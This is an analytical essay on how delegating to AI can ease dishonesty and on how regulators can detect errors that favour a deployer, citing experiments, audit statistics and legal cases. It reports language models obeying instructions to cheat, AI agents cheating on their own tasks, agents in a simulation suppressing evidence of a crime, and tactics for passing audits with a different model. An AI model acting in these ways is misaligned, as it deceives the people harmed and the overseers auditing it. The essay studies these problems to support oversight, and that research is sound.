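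The participants also acted alone and broke no law. A company has lawyers, auditors and colleagues who might object to a dishonest setting, but it also has managers with savings targets, and it can divide the work so that the person who sets the goal never sees a refused claim. The experiments are good evidence that vague controls make dishonesty easier for individuals, but we can't use them to estimate how many companies use such controls dishonestly.

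In the die-roll studies, the extra money came from the researchers, so cheating had no obvious victim. Köbis and colleagues therefore added a tax experiment in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35 percent tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent or an AI model to fill in the declaration for them. On average, they wanted the human to declare 85.0 percent of their income and the machine 82.9 percent.

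That gap is small, and the researchers found no significant difference in a die-roll version with written instructions. About a quarter of those instructions were to cheat, roughly the same share as under the rules. The dial's large effect therefore seems to come mostly from the kind of instruction it allows. A later experiment suggests that delegating to a machine also has an effect. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) had 600 people tell either a human or an AI agent how strongly to favour profit over accuracy, when cheating could cost a charity money. Participants asked for more misconduct from the AI than from the human.

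### Which agents obeyed

A dishonest instruction has no effect if the agent refuses it. In the die-roll task, human agents fully carried out 42 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although the researchers paid them for compliance. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, carried out 93 percent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 percent for humans and 61 percent for GPT-4.

In a separate die-roll test without added warnings, three models from 2024 also complied with most requests to cheat. Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent, as did the older GPT-4. The three newer models still usually cheated when given a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was a specific ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A deployer that wanted the errors would have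 no reason to add such a ban.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In a test of AI agents working in teams, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports cheating rates of zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when a teammate stayed silent, and 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Newer models don't always cheat less. On matched tasks in *CheatBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than the older GPT-5, and telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

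Those two tests measure whether agents cheat on their own tasks, not whether they obey a dishonest employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) comes closer. It describes a simulation in which agents whose main goal was to maximise a company's profits found evidence that its chief executive had silenced a whistleblower. Some agents reasoned explicitly about fraud and murder, usually acknowledged the ethical dilemma, and then suppressed the evidence.

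Replacing staff with software can also remove witnesses, such as the Michigan manager who testified that he had advised against the fraud rules. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A saved dial setting or training set could be harder to deny than a conversation.

### Whether delegating eases the conscience

Some people want to hand over a moral decision even when they can't profit from it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two studies with 5,639 participants, who were asked to choose between a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven. Some could delegate the choice to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. In the first study, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 7 percent to the human. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany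 and the United States, 28 percent delegated to the AI and 18 percent to the human.

People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to the AI, although people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate. In the second study, among people who could delegate to the AI, those deciding about real donations rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5, while those deciding about hypothetical ones rated it at 2.63. The rating didn't differ between real and hypothetical donations among people whose delegate was human. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into trusting the AI so that they can justify handing over the decision.

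The difference is small, but it suggests how an error could go unexamined without deliberate dishonesty. A manager who benefits from relying on a system may come to believe it is accurate, and then see little need to check it.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided $10 of real money between themselves and a stranger. About 35 percent chose to involve ChatGPT even though it made the task much longer, and they gave the stranger less than the others did. They may have been less generous to begin with, so the result doesn't show that using ChatGPT made them selfish.

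In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) found that people who shared a decision with a computer felt about as responsible for the outcome, and about as guilty if it was selfish, as people who shared the decision with another person. In their experiment with 399 participants, two deciders could each take €12 and leave a third person €2, but only if both agreed. Otherwise all three received €10. Only about 60 people made decisions in each group, and the results don't rule out a difference in guilt of ten points on a 100-point scale.

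The findings may differ because participants knew different amounts about the machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel told participants that their computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in an earlier round. Hüholt and Szech gave almost no information about their AI, so participants could imagine that it was wise. Managers who use commercial software often know similarly little about how it works.

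### Whether other people blame the delegator less

The main evidence that machines protect people from punishment comes from *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022). In the experiment, 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles that affected another participant's pay. Each person could let their own answers count or delegate the task, either to another participant or to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected participant could then raise or cut the delegator's pay by up to €4.

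In this experiment, less punishment means a larger bonus. After a bad result, participants gave an average bonus of €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own answers and €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm. When the available delegate was human, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could be due to chance.

The contrast between machines and humans is also weaker than it looks. When the result was bad, having delegated was worth about 44 cents with the algorithm and 10 cents with the human. The published p-values imply that a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if both gave equal protection. People didn't clearly exploit the leniency either, since the difference between the 56 percent who delegated to the algorithm and the 46 percent who delegated to the human wasn't significant. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming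 you*, likewise found that people making financial decisions for others relied on an algorithm equally whether their rewards and penalties were set before or after the outcome was known.

Feier and colleagues studied honest mistakes that earned the delegator nothing. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) studied people who did profit, by keeping money that could have gone to a charity. The 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 points to punish each selfish person. They spent 5.41 points on average when the person had received no advice, 4.33 when an AI had advised selfishness and 4.35 when a human had. Advice to be selfish thus reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a human.

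Other studies found that using an algorithm doesn't reduce blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In the first study, people blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone. In the second, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Advice from a probation officer had about the same effect as advice from an algorithm.

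Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that having an AI teammate increased, rather than reduced, the responsibility assigned to a person. In four studies with about 1,800 people, they described mistakes or misconduct by a two-member team handling bank loans. Participants assigned 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human. Participants apparently thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. The studies measured the employee's share of responsibility, not the bank's, so a deployer might escape blame while its staff receive more of it.

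### Why the findings on blame conflict

Part of the explanation may be what people thought the delegator's job was. In the German experiment, the algorithm replaced someone solving puzzles, who had no special duty to do the work personally. A judge has such a duty and still makes the final decision after hearing the algorithm's advice. Ozer and colleagues found some evidence that people blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. If so, an insurer that promised its members a physician's decision might get little sympathy for blaming its software, while a hotel that never promised a personal inspection might get more.

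The studies also measured different things. Leib and colleagues' evaluators said that selfish people who had followed an AI were more responsible than those who had followed a human, but punished both groups equally. Survey answers about responsibility may therefore predict poorly what people will pay to punish. Neither measure determines who is legally responsible, although jurors may share some of these reactions.

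Observers' knowledge of the instruction may matter more than whether a machine carried it out. Purcell and colleagues showed 300 observers how strongly someone had told an agent to favour profit, then let them pay to cancel that person's gain and help the charity instead. Observers intervened more often when the instruction was more dishonest, and they treated instructions to humans and machines the same way. Their interventions fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI. Patients and hotel guests rarely have that opportunity, because they see the refusal or the charge but not the setting that produced it.

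## How evaluators and regulators can detect errors chosen on purpose

A regulator, unlike a patient or a hotel guest, can collect thousands of decisions and check whether the mistakes mostly favour the deployer, which takes a fair count of the mistakes on each side. If they do, the regulator still has to find out whether anybody chose that pattern, using evidence of what the deployer knew, tested and changed. These are separate questions because a system's errors can be badly skewed without anyone intending it, and a manager can try to skew them and fail.

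### Counting mistakes that nobody appealed

The most direct way to count mistakes is to have independent experts decide a random sample of cases again, ideally without knowing the original outcome. The regulator draws the sample from a complete list of decisions, so the result, unlike an overturn rate, doesn't depend on who appeals.

The US health department's Inspector General used a version of this method in the study of Medicare Advantage denials described earlier. Reviewers objected to 33 of 247 refused requests, or 13 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). For a simple random sample of n cases with an error rate of e, the 95 percent margin of error is about

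1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n),

which comes to 4 percentage points here. The true share was therefore probably between 9 and 18 percent. The insurers had refused 12,273 requests that week, Common Dreams (2022) reported, so roughly 1,100 to 2,200 of those refusals were wrong. (The Inspector General sampled several subgroups separately, which changes the exact margin slightly.)

Appeals would have revealed few of these mistakes. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) found that only 3 percent of the denials in its sample were both wrong and reversed within three months. Insurers reversed every wrongful denial that someone appealed, but more than three quarters of the wrongful denials still stood.

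The insurers' trade group AHIP called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018. That figure and the report's can both be right. If insurers deny 5 percent of requests and 13 percent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly refuse about one request in 150.

The precision of an estimate depends mostly on the size of the sample, not on how many decisions the deployer makes. Random re-reviews of American unemployment insurance decisions, which have run for years, show this. According to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), every state must take part, and investigators re-examine at least 150 cases a year for each of three types of denial. They interview people again instead of relying only on the file. In 2023, they checked 134 of California's 157,362 denials for insufficient past earnings and found that about 26 percent were improper. In Georgia, they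 checked 146 of 14,267 and found that about 35 percent were improper. The margin of error is between 7 and 8 points in both states, although California had 11 times as many denials.

A regulator also has to sample approvals, because refusals show errors in only one direction. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year and pays 90,000, and reviewers check 400 of each. They find that 15 percent of the refusals and 2 percent of the payments were mistakes. That suggests about 1,500 wrongful refusals and 1,800 wrongful payments a year, even though the error rate is much higher for refusals. The number of wrongful payments could be anywhere from about 600 to 3,000, so the regulator would need a larger sample of payments before calling the errors one-sided. Mixing approvals with refusals also stops reviewers from guessing the original decision.

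Reviewers also need an agreed standard. Some insurers in the Inspector General's study applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI. The reviewers counted the requests denied on these grounds as meeting Medicare's coverage rules, but the Inspector General acknowledged that official guidance didn't make clear whether insurers could use such criteria. In such cases, an insurer can accept the reviewers' count and still argue that they applied the wrong standard.

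### Inferring the cost ratio

An auditor can work out from a deployer's threshold how heavily it weighs one kind of error against the other, as with the 19-to-1 ratio at Meta, but only if the scores are calibrated. Miscalibrated scores can hide a skewed ratio. Suppose an insurer refuses claims that its software rates as at least 50 percent likely to be invalid, which appears to treat both errors equally. The auditor re-reviews 200 refused claims with scores just above 50 percent and finds that only 40 were invalid. The true probability near the threshold is therefore about 20 percent, so the insurer is acting as though one wrongly paid claim were as bad as four wrongly refused ones. Allowing for sampling error, the ratio is between about three and six to one.

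To detect errors chosen on purpose, the auditor has to check claims near the threshold between approval and refusal. Most refused claims may be obviously invalid, so an insurer could be right in 85 percent of its refusals and still refuse every doubtful claim.

The calculation is harder with human reviewers because they may not share a threshold. Feng and colleagues show that pooling the results of reviewers with different thresholds makes them look less well informed than they are. Calculating figures separately for each reviewer helps, but some reviewers may also know things that aren't in the data, such as how a patient looked or what she said.

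### When flags prove right more often for one group

Regulators often can't see a system's scores or thresholds, but an outcome test requires only the results. It compares how often flags prove right across groups of people or deployers. If re-reviewers uphold 90 percent of one insurer's refusals and 70 percent of another's, the second insurer appears to refuse claims on weaker evidence.

That conclusion can be wrong if the two groups differ in how their risks are spread. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from traffic stops. Some white drivers have a 1 percent chance of carrying contraband and the others have a 75 percent chance. Some Black drivers have a 1 percent chance and the others have a 50 percent chance. Police apply the same threshold to everyone, searching any driver with at least a 10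 percent chance. They find contraband in 75 percent of their searches of white drivers and 50 percent of their searches of Black drivers, which makes it look as if they set a lower bar for searching Black drivers.

The test can even point in the wrong direction. In another example, Simoiu and colleagues describe two situations that produce identical search statistics for "red" and "blue" drivers.

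| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold in the first situation | 30% | 35% |
| Search threshold in the second situation | 30% | 25% |

Police apply the lower search threshold to red drivers in the first situation and to blue drivers in the second. In both, they search red drivers more often and find less, so they seem to be treating red drivers more harshly. The second situation looks this way because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out. More of them are clearly innocent, which keeps the number of searches down, and more are clearly suspicious, which makes the searches more successful.

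*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) shows when an auditor can trust such figures. Gaebler and Goel combine the outcome test with a comparison of how often people in each group are flagged. They prove that when both indicate discrimination against the same group, the conclusion is correct if one condition holds. As risk increases, a given group's share of the people at each risk level must either only rise or only fall. The second situation in the table fails this condition, because blue drivers are overrepresented at both low and high risk. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law-school admissions, bail and police searches.

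Their checks compared racial groups, so they don't show that the condition holds between two insurers with different customers. A deployer can also break the condition by ignoring relevant information about one group, which makes that group's risks look more alike. Gaebler and Goel suggest that a clear failure of the condition might raise suspicion that someone discarded evidence to hide discrimination.

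Comparisons between insurers are still useful for deciding where to investigate. In a letter to CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited the Inspector General's findings on requests for inpatient rehabilitation. CVS denied 80 percent of these requests in June 2024, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41 percent. The letter also gives 50.7 percent for CVS in the same month, apparently for the same kind of request, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The Inspector General said it was unclear why some insurers denied so many more requests than others. As with WISeR's vendors, the difference could come from the insurer or from the requests it received. Re-reviewing a random sample from each insurer would help show which.

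Regulators often adjust such comparisons for differences between customers, and a poor choice of adjustment can hide the problem. If a bank discriminates by neighbourhood, as in the earlier lending example, an analyst who compares only borrowers from the same neighbourhood will find nothing wrong (*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, 2018). Similarly, an insurer might say that it denies more care because its software predicts shorter recoveries. A regulator that compares only patients with the same predicted recovery time will miss any error in the predictions.

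### Errors that follow the money

Once a regulator has found that errors favour the deployer, it can investigate why by looking for a change in how the deployer or its vendor gets paid. Suppose an insurer starts paying its vendor a share of the savings on back surgery, and random re-review shows wrongful refusals rising from 5 to 12 percent of all back surgery decisions. The innocent explanation is that something else changed at the same time, such as the software, the staff or the mix of patients.

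A comparison with services still under the old payment rule can rule out some of these explanations. If wrongful refusals of knee surgery rose only from 5 to 6 percent, about 6 points of the 7-point rise remain unexplained. With 400 decisions per service in each period, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Rerunning old back-surgery files through the new software would show whether the program had changed. A sudden jump on the day the payment rule took effect would be more convincing than a gradual rise, as with the change to the immigration detention tool.

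When a payment rule has a cut-off, regulators can also check whether an unusual number of cases fall just short of it. For example, the planned WISeR exemption would free doctors from review if they had at least nine approvals out of ten requests. If an unusual number of doctors had exactly eight, the vendor might be refusing requests on purpose to keep them under review. A regulator could check whether this bunching existed before the exemption was announced, and re-review the refusals that kept doctors just below the cut-off.

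Even a strong link between pay and errors doesn't prove that a manager planned the errors. Reviewers might become stricter on their own because they know their employer benefits. The evidence would still show that the payment rule caused errors, which may be enough reason to change the rule.

Repair times can show how a deployer treats errors it already knows about. An insurer may fix overpayments sooner than underpayments simply because overpayments appear in its accounts and are easier to find. To rule this out, a regulator can measure repair time from when staff first recorded each fault, and compare faults that affected similar amounts of money and were about equally hard to fix. If engineers typically repaired the costly faults in six days and the profitable ones in 90, difficulty in finding the faults couldn't explain the difference.

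In the Inspector General's study, some insurers refused to pay valid claims because of system errors, such as incorrect settings for a provider's coverage, and admitted the error after the provider complained. The same wrong setting could affect many other claims, so a regulator can also check whether the insurer found and paid those. Paying only the disputed claim would be strong evidence that the insurer tolerated the error.

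### Rejected models and missing counts

A deployer that considered a fairer model and rejected it has more to explain than one that never had an alternative. Suppose two models each make 50 mistakes on the same 1,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly pays 10, and the second makes 25 mistakes of each kind. If managers saw both results and picked the first model because it saved more money, they chose the 15 extra wrongful refusals. The two versions of the Catalan prison tool described earlier show that such choices can exist in practice.

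CVS may have faced a choice of this kind. Senate investigators found that the company had developed a model to "Maximize Approvals" and judged it too costly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. But a model can approve more requests by approving more invalid ones, and AJMC's *Insurers’ AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* reports that CVS thought many of the approvals should have been denials. CVS told Becker’s Hospital Review that the Senate report "significantly misrepresents" its practices and relied on many outdated documents (*Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*).

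These accounts don't show whether the rejected model was as accurate as the process CVS kept. To find out, a regulator could run both on the same requests and have independent doctors decide which requests were valid. If the model's extra approvals were mostly mistakes, CVS had a good reason to reject it. If they were mostly correct, most of the cost that worried CVS was for care it owed its members.

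Missing measurements are harder to interpret. An insurer may check its payments every month but never its refusals, either because auditors have always asked about payments or because re-reviewing medical decisions is expensive. The cost is easy to estimate. If a doctor charges $200 to review a file, a sample of 250 costs $50,000, the price of five $10,000 treatments. A national insurer could hardly object to that cost, though a small clinic reasonably might.

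A public agency can also measure errors in one direction less completely. O'Rourke notes that the federal reviews of unemployment denials don't estimate how much money wrongly refused workers lost, although a 1998 pilot study put it at more than 3 percent of all regular state benefits paid. The omission doesn't prove a plan to save money. A record that managers rejected a staff proposal to count wrongful refusals, or stopped counting after a bad result, would be stronger evidence.

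Unexpectedly large savings should also prompt a check. AJMC reports that CVS predicted savings of $4 million from using AI to reduce spending on nursing homes, and later data showed potential savings of $77 million. There may have been more unnecessary care than CVS expected, or the insurer may have been refusing valid requests. Re-reviewing a sample of the refused requests would show whether valid ones were among them.

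### Records of tuning and targets

Internal records can connect a skewed result to a management decision. Examples include Allstate's memo about tuning Colossus 20 percent below its average settlements and naviHealth's reported 1 percent target for nursing-home stays. Such records usually show that managers wanted lower payments or shorter stays, which doesn't prove they wanted wrong decisions.

Minutes from UnitedHealthcare, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained for its 2024 report, show how hard it can be to tell whether errors were chosen on purpose. In April 2021, a company committee heard that early tests of an "auto authorization" model had made reviews faster and increased the share of requests denied. When it tentatively approved the model the following month, it therefore knew that denials were likely to increase.

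The additional denials may have an innocent explanation. According to the minutes, the company checked them and found "contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning medical reasons against the treatment. If so, the model helped staff correct mistaken approvals. The investigators also acknowledged that clinicians still made the denials.

A regulator could test this explanation by re-reviewing only the requests that the old process would have approved and the new one denied. It could also ask whether the company had looked for mistakes in both directions, since a thorough reviewer would sometimes find evidence for treatment that the original reviewer had missed. If the company tested only for wrongful approvals, the old process could have looked too generous even if it had wrongly refused just as many requests.

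Few deployers are likely to write down that they chose a setting because it would refuse more valid claims, and the delegation experiments suggest that managers may not need to ask for mistakes explicitly. So a lack of incriminating records is weak evidence of innocence, especially if the deployer keeps few records of any kind.

### Passing an audit with one model and using another

All these tests assume that the auditor examines the system the deployer actually uses. A deployer that recognises the auditor's test cases could answer them with a fairer model and keep the profitable one for customers. It could also change the model after passing the audit, or give the auditor a misleading selection of past decisions. Three recent papers study these tactics in audits of fairness between groups, but not in audits for errors that favour the deployer.

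*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who sends a company a batch of cases and compares approval rates for two groups. The company changes as few answers as it can to make the rates equal. The auditor also has a set of cases with known correct answers, and becomes suspicious if the company gets too many of them wrong.

Suppose a company approves 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another. It can hide the gap by refusing ten more people in the first group and approving ten more in the second. If the 20 decisions it changed were correct and its error rate was 15 percent, the rate rises to 25 percent. An auditor who expects an honest model to be wrong at most 20 percent of the time will notice, but one who allows 30 percent won't.

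Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor must keep its knowledge of the correct answers secret. A company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. In their experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Auditing as many as 5,000 cases eliminated the hidden gap in only one of the four settings, where the task was to judge whether a celebrity was smiling. Honest models make similar numbers of mistakes on that task because it is easy, so the auditor can set a strict limit.

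*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the company chooses which of its records the auditor sees. The auditor compares two groups by dividing the lower approval rate by the higher one, and a common rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8. If a company approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, the ratio is 0.67. But it could select 100 people from each group, with 55 approvals in the first and 45 in the second, to get a ratio of 0.82. Every record would be genuine, and the difference between the sample and the company's real approval rates would look like chance.

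Lafargue and colleagues tested how much a company could raise its reported ratio by choosing its sample, if a regulator compared that sample with the full data using seven statistical tests. On one set of income data, the true ratio was 0.67. A sample of 10 percent of the records could show a ratio of 0.95 without failing any test. With 20 percent of the records, the highest ratio that passed every test was 0.84. On some other datasets, the company could improve its ratio only slightly. The paper recommends that auditors use large samples and several different tests, get access to the full data, and not let companies pick the sample freely.

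Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask what a company can do after an honest audit if it only has to keep the audited decisions unchanged. In their example, two groups have six people each. The company approves four people in the first group and two in the second, so the approval rates differ by one third. After the audit, the company changes only decisions that were not audited. It approves one more person in the first group and one fewer in the second, which doubles the gap to two thirds.

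They prove that a company with a flexible enough model can always widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s,

where B is the number of people audited and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap, namely everyone it refused in the favoured group and everyone it approved in the other. Here N is 4 and s is 6, so even if the auditor checks two of those four people, the company can widen the gap by 2/6, or one third. In experiments with real models, companies had less room to cheat than the formula allows, but larger audits still didn't remove it entirely.

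### How far these results apply to one-sided error

A system can treat groups equally and still make errors that favour its deployer. For example, an insurer that wrongly refuses 30 percent of valid claims from men and 30 percent from women could pass a test that compares the two groups. To detect these errors, an auditor has to know which claims were valid, which usually means reviewing them again.

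The weakness that Verma and colleagues describe also applies here, because it doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. If an audit covers 500 of 10,000 claims, the insurer can honour those 500 decisions and become harsher on the other 9,500. Their exact formula doesn't apply, since it concerns a gap between groups. An insurer could also choose the sample itself and hand over its most clearly justified refusals, although the tests used by Lafargue and colleagues might detect this if those refusals looked different from the others in the full data.

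The defence proposed by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues would largely fail against a company that hides wrongful refusals. It relies on the fact that a company hiding a gap between groups has to give the auditor some wrong answers. A company hiding wrongful refusals gives the auditor more right answers than it gives its customers, so its test results would look unusually good, and an auditor watching for too many mistakes wouldn't become suspicious.

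A better defence is for the auditor to take a random sample of recent cases, run them through the model it approved, and check whether customers received the same answers. If the live system differs in 2 percent of cases, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one difference. The deployer can't prepare for this check if it doesn't learn which cases are in the sample until after it has decided them. The auditor could also submit test claims that look like ordinary ones, if the law allows it.

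Some differences will be innocent, because companies update software and human reviewers overrule it. The deployer should be able to explain each one with a dated record of the update or the reviewer's reasons.

### The powers a regulator would need

A regulator needs four powers to run these checks. It must be able to obtain decision logs that record each case's inputs, score, threshold, software version and final outcome, including any change a human made. It must also be able to obtain version records that show which tests managers saw and which models they rejected. It must be able to draw its own random sample from all decisions, including those nobody appealed. Finally, it needs access to the live system without giving notice, so that the deployer can't prepare a special model. A regulator can protect patients' medical details and companies' trade secrets by examining the records confidentially.

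American unemployment insurance comes closest to providing the third power. Every week, states take random samples of paid and denied claims, and independent state investigators audit them, according to U.S. Department of Labor guidance for the 2025 samples. In August 2025, the White House budget office renewed the authority to collect this information until August 2028, the department reported. However, the state agencies draw the samples of their own decisions, a weakness that Lafargue and colleagues would recognise. The programme also audits claims rather than software, so it could reveal a high rate of wrongful denials without showing which setting caused them.

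Oversight of Medicare Advantage is less complete. The Inspector General could obtain case files for its random sample, but its study covered a single week. In their 2026 letter to CVS, the senators asked for information on denials, appeals and reversals for each type of facility, along with records about algorithms and complaints. They also asked how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice ending their coverage, which could reveal whether an insurer keeps repeating decisions that were overturned. But the letter is a request rather than a subpoena, and the senators didn't ask for a random sample of unappealed denials.

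The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires high-risk systems to record their operation automatically, and lets authorities examine technical documents, training data and, in limited circumstances, source code. Its list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits, but not hotel fees or the value of a wrecked car. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

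The EU's Digital Services Act already lets the European Commission demand access to large online platforms' databases and algorithms. The Commission could use this power to obtain the records behind a threshold like Meta's. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for platforms' internal data to study risks such as illegal content. Neither EU law requires regular re-review of a random sample of refused or rejected cases, so a regulator could have full access to a system and still not know how many of its decisions were wrong.

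## Whether "the algorithm decided" protects a deployer in law

A deployer whose system makes profitable errors may say that "the algorithm decided". This can mean that the machine acted on its own, that nobody intended the harm, that the vendor is responsible, or that a human made the final decision. A deployer can't easily make all four arguments together, because a human can't have made a decision that the machine made on its own. Courts also treat the four arguments very differently.

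### The machine acted on its own

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow retroactive applications. The airline gained two full fares from the chatbot's mistake, provided it didn't have to honour the answer.

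Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website. Because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, he ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

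The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's summary of an argument the airline never explained, though news reports have attributed them to the airline. A better-prepared defendant might have made the argument more persuasively. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem.

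California has since banned the argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant using this defence successfully, so the law mainly guards against future attempts.

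AB 316 leaves other defences open. An insurer can still dispute causation, for example by showing that a patient would have gone without the treatment anyway. It can argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, or that the patient's doctor was partly at fault for sending the wrong records. The patient must still prove every part of her claim.

The trade group TechNet warned that California's AB 316 risked creating strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. Opponents also feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025, the state senate added wording that clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The Children's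 Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that the senate's changes ended the opposition.

A company can't defend itself by saying that its software acted alone, but it could still argue that the software's autonomy made its behavior impossible to foresee. That argument is more plausible for one bizarre output than for a pattern of errors. An insurer will find it harder to claim surprise at its system's thousandth wrongful refusal than at its first.

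A company might also deny that its software counts as artificial intelligence. AB 316 covers systems that "infer" from their inputs how to produce outputs, and Michigan's MiDAS, which followed fixed rules, might not qualify. But this argument would do little to help the company, because it can hardly claim that the software acted on its own if the software only followed rules the company chose.

A Texas law that took effect on the same day as AB 316 focuses instead on intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026. Even where no statute bans it, the argument that the machine acted on its own is therefore a poor defence unless the deployer can argue convincingly that the outcome was not foreseeable.

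### Nobody intended the harm

Whether a lack of intent helps the deployer depends on what the plaintiff is suing for. The table gives the usual American rules, which vary by state.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the defendant's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Nothing |
| Negligence | Nothing, but the defendant must have failed to take reasonable care |
| Discriminatory effect ("disparate impact") | Nothing |
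| Fraud | It knew a statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true |
| Helping another company discriminate, under California law | It knew the other company was breaking the law |
| Intentional discrimination | It meant to treat a group worse |

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, shows that the same facts can support one kind of claim but not another. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

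In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its applicant-screening tools had discriminatory effects, but under earlier rulings, knowing that a policy hurts a group isn't the same as intending it to. Lin said he could ask to restore the claims if he later found evidence of intent. She let his disparate-impact claims continue because they require only that a specific practice caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group.

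Disparate impact law wouldn't help the customers of an insurer that wrongly refuses valid claims from every group at the same rate. They would have to rely on their contracts, negligence law or insurance law.

Where a claim does require intent, plaintiffs rarely have a confession. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they often prove intent from the defendant's conduct and what the defendant presumably knew. Records of rejected models and tuning decisions can therefore be important evidence, though they may show only a wish to save money.

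### Whether it pays not to measure errors

An insurer that never samples its refusals can truthfully say that it didn't know how many were wrong. This doesn't always protect it, because courts sometimes treat a defendant that avoided the truth as if it had known. The US Supreme Court defined this wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. The defendant must believe that a fact is very likely true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that dispute had copied a rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

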